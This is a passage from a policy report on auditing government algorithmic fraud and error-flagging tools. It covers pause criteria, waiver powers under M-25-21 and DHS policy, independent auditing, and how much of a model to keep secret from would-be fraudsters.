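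Some faults justify a pause without any sampling, such as a broken data feed like the one in Allegheny County, a legal change the software does not yet reflect, or an error that has already led staff to stop payments wrongly. The agency may need to switch off only one type of flag. It should also compare the tool with whatever would replace it, because stopping can mean returning to caseworkers' own biases, as Amsterdam's officials knew when they ended their trial.

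A limit on a tool means little if the people running the tool can waive it. M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular tool, but only with a written risk assessment and, in most cases, a public summary. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's policy now lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The department says waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

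### Who should audit

The team that built a tool should not decide what counts as an error. VA's project office decided this for its own tool and reported perfect accuracy for summary sheets in which other reviewers found many faults. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer inside the agency, which is an improvement, but that person reviews the impact assessment and may never look at a flagged case.

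Inspectors general are independent and have access to files, and they produced most of the useful evidence on Insight and VA's software. However, they visit rarely, and their recent audits have focused on paperwork. In September 2026, the tax inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service inconsistently tracked how it checks data quality for high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The same month, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Good records and correct classification make testing possible, but they do not measure how many flags are wrong.

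The agency's quality staff could review the quarterly samples, and an outside auditor could judge some of the same cases again. If the auditor rechecked 50 of the 196 flags and disagreed about 15, the agency would need to correct its precision figure and perhaps its reference standard. State auditors could do this rechecking for tools like Michigan's, which M-25-21 does not cover.

### What can stay secret

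DWP and ACC both withhold details of their tools because they say people could exploit them. This is a fair concern for risk flags. If applicants knew that a model uses the age of a bank account, and knew the threshold, some fraudsters would use older accounts. The model would then miss more fraud, and a larger share of the people it flagged would be honest people who had not changed their behaviour.

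Some accuracy figures could help fraudsters. If an agency published that its software finds only 5 percent of undeclared self-employment, fraudsters would know that the software usually misses it. The agency could instead give auditors the results for each flag type in confidence, and publish the tool's overall precision, the number of people it stops, the results for different groups and the dates of its tests. Fraudsters would learn very little from these figures about how to avoid a flag.

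Random checks make it less important to keep the model's rules secret, because people can't avoid the checks by learning the rules. An agency that randomly reviews some unflagged claims to measure accuracy therefore also gets some deterrence from those reviews.

The argument hardly applies to issue flags, since the software is checking the agency's own writing. Under M-25-21, agencies are to release their AI code publicly where practicable, unless release would create an identifiable risk, for example to an agency's operations. An agency would struggle to identify such a risk in releasing a rule that compares two lifting limits in a draft.

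An agency can also keep the model secret without withholding the facts of a claimant's own case. The warehouse worker needs to know that a record lists her as still employed, because she may be the only person who can show that she left, but she does not need to know how much weight the software gives to tax records.
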